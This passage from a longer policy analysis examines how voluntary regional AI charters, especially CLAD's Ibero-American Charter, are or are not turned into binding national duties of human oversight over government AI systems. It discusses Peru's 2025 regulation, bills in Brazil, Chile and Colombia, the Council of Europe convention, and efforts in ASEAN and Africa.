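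In Spain, the transparency group Civio found that BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills, was wrongly refusing some people. Civio asked for the source code in 2018, and the government refused. Civio lost in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code in September 2025. Seven years is a long wait for people with unpaid electricity bills, but the judgment should make such requests easier.

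Collective action therefore depends on a few organisations with money, expertise and patience, and they will tend to challenge large national schemes rather than a town's benefit model. EU law on representative actions is little help, because it protects consumers against traders and a benefits office is not a trader. A national audit authority like the one CLAD proposes could fill part of this gap if it had the staff to select systems by the harm they might do, without waiting for a complaint.

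More simply, once the household proves that its old job had ended, the city itself could search the year's refusals for every other case in which the tax register and the application disagree, instead of correcting only that one claim. The software already holds both figures, so the search would take minutes, though reviewing the results would take longer. A law could require this search after every successful appeal that reveals a fault likely to affect others, which would help the many people who don't appeal.

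## How voluntary charters become national rules

CLAD can't give orders to a town hall, so a duty to supervise a benefit model, or to search the year's refusals for similar errors, has to come from a national legislature, a ministry or a court. Roughly five things have to happen before CLAD's sentence on human monitoring changes what a caseworker does.

1. A government endorses the regional text.
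2. It writes human supervision into a national strategy, statute or regulation.
3. A ministry or agency turns that into instructions, for instance on who may override a risk score and when.
4. Someone trains the reviewers and pays for their time.
5. An authority checks whether they do the work, and can act if they don't.

CLAD's governing council took the first step for the whole region by approving the Charter in 2023. Each government has to take the remaining steps itself, and Criado explains that each also decides how to apply the Charter within its own legal system.

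### What governments had to work with

Most of the governments were badly equipped to turn CLAD's Charter into national rules. Between 8 May and 10 June 2023, while CLAD was preparing the Charter, Criado surveyed the heads of administrative modernisation in 15 Latin American countries, and all 15 replied. They rated statements about their own central government from 1 (no agreement) to 7 (full agreement).

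| Statement about the central government | Average rating |
|---|---|
| It has the leadership needed to develop AI | 3.60 |
| Its technological infrastructure is adequate for AI | 2.73 |
| It gives AI enough importance | 2.67 |
| Its staff have adequate AI skills | 2.40 |
| Legislation covers its use of AI | 2.13 |
| Its budget for adopting AI is adequate | 2.07 |

With 15 respondents, the small gaps between averages mean very little. The ratings for legislation and budget total 32 and 31 points, so one official answering 2 instead of 1 could account for the difference. But every average is below the scale's midpoint of 4, and the low ratings are more believable because senior officials have some reason to flatter their own governments. The averages also hide large differences between countries. The budget ratings vary so much that at least one respondent must have answered 5 or higher.

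The survey measured officials' opinions, not the actual number of trained staff or the size of budgets. Eleven of the 15 respondents named regulation as a main obstacle to AI. Since they also rated existing legislation very low, most of them probably meant that rules were missing, not that there were too many. Nine named the budget, and only two named control by suppliers, although CLAD later gave independence from companies a prominent place in the Charter.

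The same officials had high expectations of AI, rating its expected benefits at 6.47 for productivity and 6.40 for efficiency. They worried most about dehumanisation (4.80) and mostly disagreed that government AI would reinforce prejudice against minorities (2.53). This could weaken supervision, because a manager who doesn't expect biased results has little reason to pay people to look for them.

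### Peru's route to a binding duty

Peru is an example of the later steps. Its July 2023 AI law contains mainly general principles. According to CELE, a research centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, the most detailed rules came two years later in a regulation. The prime minister's office (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, 2025) issued the regulation as a decree signed by the president.

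The regulation makes human supervision a guiding principle and requires public bodies to provide it when they use a high-risk system for decisions that could significantly affect people in health, education, justice, finance, or access to social programmes and basic services. The supervisors must be trained so that the system's results don't bias them, and they must be able to stop, correct or invalidate its decisions. Private companies have the same duty, as the digital rights group Hiperderecho explains in *IA en el Perú* (2025).

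These conditions are much more specific than CLAD's call for monitoring, but they don't cover how much time an official has. An official with 36 seconds for each refusal could have the training and the override button but no chance to use them properly.

Peru's list of high-risk uses is better than the European one in at least one respect, because it covers systems that determine who gets into a social programme, who loses access and in what order applicants are served. A model that a city used only to send some households to a slower queue would therefore be high-risk. The list also includes systems that endanger fundamental rights and are very hard for people to supervise.

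Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effects before developing or introducing it, but this assessment is voluntary for companies. Public bodies must also publish the source code of publicly funded AI systems, subject to existing law on public software and access to information. In Spain, Civio needed seven years to obtain the code of one program.

Peru's regulation defines AI systems much as the AI Act does, so it probably leaves out plain calculators and schemes like Robodebt. Peru did not write CLAD's broader definition into law.

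The regulation took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the law firm Osterling's *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), but the duties of public bodies begin in stages.

| Public body | Deadline |
|---|---|
| National government, Congress and courts | September 2026 |
| Regional governments, public universities, social health insurance | September 2027 |
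| Municipalities of types A to C | September 2028 |
| Municipalities of types D to G | None; optional, depending on resources |

Compliance is optional for the smaller municipalities, which are probably the great majority. CLAD had wanted the Charter to serve small authorities with few resources above all, but in Peru they have no binding duty. The exemption is understandable, since a town hall with one caseworker can't set up much of a review system. But a household there may still lose its benefit because of software that a larger city would have to supervise.

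Peru's government ordered public bodies, including the larger authorities, to carry out the regulation within their existing budgets. If the hypothetical city were in Peru, it would have to take its six reviewers away from other work or review less.

Enforcement is indirect. A secretariat in the prime minister's office supervises the rules. It reports officials to the Comptroller General, Peru's public auditor, if they fail to apply the rules, and refers suspected rights violations to the responsible authority. Anyone can report misuse of AI online. A bill in the Congreso de la República would state explicitly that authorities can inspect for breaches of the AI law and punish them under each sector's rules, apparently because its sponsors think the present arrangement isn't clear enough.

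### Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico

Brazil's AI bill was introduced in May 2023, and the Senate passed it in December 2024. The original text had a long clause on supervision, which required the people overseeing a high-risk system to have the same five abilities as in Article 14 of the AI Act, listed in the same order. The bill also promised citizens a human explanation and human review of important decisions by public bodies.

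Chile's government introduced a bill in May 2024 with the more general principle that AI systems should be tools that serve people, respect their dignity and personal autonomy, and can be appropriately controlled and overseen by people. This would help a judge interpret the law, but a caseworker would still need someone to explain what "appropriately" means for a housing claim.

In Colombia, two bills from 2025, numbers 042 and 043, left gaps in meaningful human supervision, in people's means of contesting automated decisions and in independent audits. Judges, however, already have instructions on using AI. In August 2024, after a judge had used ChatGPT in a case about an autistic child's healthcare costs, the Constitutional Court held in ruling T-323 that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to provide guidance. The council issued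 guidelines that December, turning the principle into an instruction in about four months without a new statute, though only for the courts.

Mexico chose principles in 2026. A ministry can turn principles into instructions faster than a legislature can pass a law, but until it does, the principles bind caseworkers no more than the Charter does.

Some governments may not want such duties. Niubox (2025), a consultancy, praises El Salvador's law for its strong focus on enabling AI and for giving the national AI agency the job of promoting it. An agency with that job has less reason to check whether a benefits office has enough reviewers.

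### Where the wording came from

Documented influence of the Ibero-American Charter on any of these supervision clauses is hard to find. Peru's law and Brazil's original bill predate the Charter, so they can't have borrowed from it. The later texts could have, but their wording and references mostly point to other sources.

| Text | Evidence of its origins | Likeliest model |
|---|---|---|
| Peru's regulation | Tells officials to follow OECD principles; includes training against biased reliance | OECD and AI Act |
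| Brazil's bill | Five abilities in the same order as Article 14 | European Commission's 2021 proposal |
| Chile's bill | Nearly the same sentence as one the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 | AI Act negotiations |
| Colombia's court ruling | Draws on UNESCO's work on AI and the courts | UNESCO |

Peru's voluntary standards borrow from varied sources. A South Korean government agency and staff of a Korean consulting firm prepared the Peruvian government's *Estándares Éticos de la IA para el Gobierno Digital de Perú* (2024) in a joint project. The standards' comparison tables include material from the EU, the World Health Organization, Australia, Google and an international engineers' association. Under the standards, AI should support people and respect their autonomy and decisions. This is close to CLAD's first principle, but it could have come from almost any of these sources.

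Peru's high-risk category for systems that are very complex to supervise is probably the closest parallel with the Charter, because CLAD had a similar concern about systems whose self-learning hinders oversight. The resemblance doesn't prove that Peru drew on the Charter. Matching risk levels would be even weaker evidence, since CLAD's levels follow the European proposal and a country with three levels might have copied either text.

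The Charter can also influence legislators through meetings, but this is harder to trace because a legislator who attends may well have read the Charter without citing it. Legislators met in Uruguay's Chamber of Deputies on 24 March 2026, and the Internet Governance Forum's *Fourth Regional Parliamentary Summit on the Future of Digital Governance* (2026) includes a joint declaration and an annex on current parliamentary initiatives. Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, has a parliament that can recommend rules to its members but can't impose them. The Parlamento del MERCOSUR's *Uso ético y responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) opens by citing the bloc's treaties and a 2023 declaration on AI by its human rights ministers.

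### Binding states by ratification

Unlike a voluntary charter, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention binds the states that ratify it. Article 8 obliges them to have adequate oversight requirements suited to the context and risks of AI systems. Signing the treaty without ratifying it doesn't create this duty.

Albania became the treaty's 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe, which had listed only two ratifications by 26 November. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, two months after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101. *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), the monthly log of the Council of Europe's treaty office, records that Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, though some lists still show only the EU.

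The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, as the legal journal eucrim explains, and at least three must come from member states of the Council of Europe. Three more ratifications are needed, at least two of them from member states, since the EU is not one. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. If the fifth ratification came on 10 March 2027, for example, the treaty would bind its parties from 1 July.

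The treaty would change nothing for a caseworker until the government acted, because each party chooses its own measures. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, whose oversight duties for benefit systems don't start until December 2027. Each party must report on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. This may be the treaty's most useful feature, because a government that has to describe its oversight to other governments will find it harder to do nothing.

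Uruguay signed the Council of Europe's treaty in September 2025 and was the first Latin American country to do so, according to the Council. It could eventually have both the voluntary Charter and a binding treaty. Because Uruguay is not a member of the Council, it would have to help pay for the treaty's monitoring. The cost is modest but may discourage poorer countries.

### Follow-up in the Islamic world, Southeast Asia and Africa

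ICESCO and Saudi Arabia's SDAIA signed an agreement on 15 December 2025 to put the Riyadh Charter into practice. It provides for joint initiatives, training and the safe use of AI in member states. The states themselves didn't sign it, so it gives their officials no new duties. ICESCO listed seven headings for the agreement. Human control, one of the Charter's governance principles, isn't among them, and the nearest heading is "humanity". The seven closely match the AI ethics principles that SDAIA had already published for Saudi Arabia, so a national text seems to have shaped the regional programme. An index of each country's readiness for AI could put some pressure on governments that don't want to rank low. To encourage human oversight, it would have to measure whether officials can override a system, because a country can have excellent data centres without having anyone to review automated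 decisions.

ASEAN leaves its members to apply its AI principles, and the results are very uneven. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Singapore has built a testing toolkit called AI Verify, Malaysia has set up a national AI office and Indonesia has announced plans for a regulation. Vietnam went further and passed a binding AI law in December 2025. Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos are still at an early stage of using AI. The Lowy Institute recommends a regional review of how members apply the principles, an AI office in every country, and technical and financial help for countries that are behind. Because ASEAN has limited enforcement powers, it could hardly force a government to act on such a review, though the findings could embarrass it.

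The African Union planned to carry out its strategy in phases from 2025 to 2030, starting with national strategies, governance bodies, training and fundraising. Some members had started well before then, with Mauritius publishing a national strategy in 2018 and Rwanda adopting an AI policy in 2023. The regional plan could give many others a reason to begin and help them attract donors. Because the plan focuses on development, human supervision has to compete for money with electricity, internet access and data centres, which a finance minister might reasonably fund first.

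### Do voluntary texts change anything?

Sceptics can point to Peru, where the duty to supervise AI comes from a national regulation that shows no clear sign of the Charter's influence. A voluntary charter may even delay such a duty, because a government that has endorsed one can tell critics it has already acted. The Lowy Institute thinks ASEAN's approach could "slip into insignificance" without follow-through and risks fragmenting as members follow European, American or Chinese models.

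The case for voluntary texts is that governments with few resources already borrow their rules. Peru's standards came partly from Korean consultants, and Brazil's and Chile's clauses came largely from Europe. For a small ministry, a draft about public administration in its own language is probably more useful than a European law designed partly around product safety. Voluntary texts also let countries at very different stages take part, and they are easier to revise when the technology changes. Shared wording could help with suppliers too. If 15 governments ask for the same override function, a company has good reason to build it in, while a small country that asks alone may have to pay extra.

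Suppose a ministry needs 1,000 hours to write proper instructions on supervision. Fifteen countries working separately would spend 15,000 hours. If they shared a draft that took 2,000 hours to write and 100 hours to adapt in each country, they would spend 3,500. But sharing a draft only reduces the one-time work of writing instructions, not the review needed every year, which takes about 9,300 hours in the hypothetical city alone.

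Binding rules can also lack funding or be delayed. Peru's regulation is binding but provides no new money, and the EU has postponed its oversight duties. The African Union's 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and personal data took nine years to enter into force. Charters are voluntary, but the strongest argument against relying on them is that they leave reviewers unfunded, as some laws also do.

CLAD could repeat the 2023 survey to find out how much has changed. It could also ask each government for the written instruction that tells officials when to override a system, and how many hours they have to do so. If the rating for legislation had risen well above 2.13 but the rating for budgets had stayed close to 2.07, the region would have gained rules without the people to carry them out.
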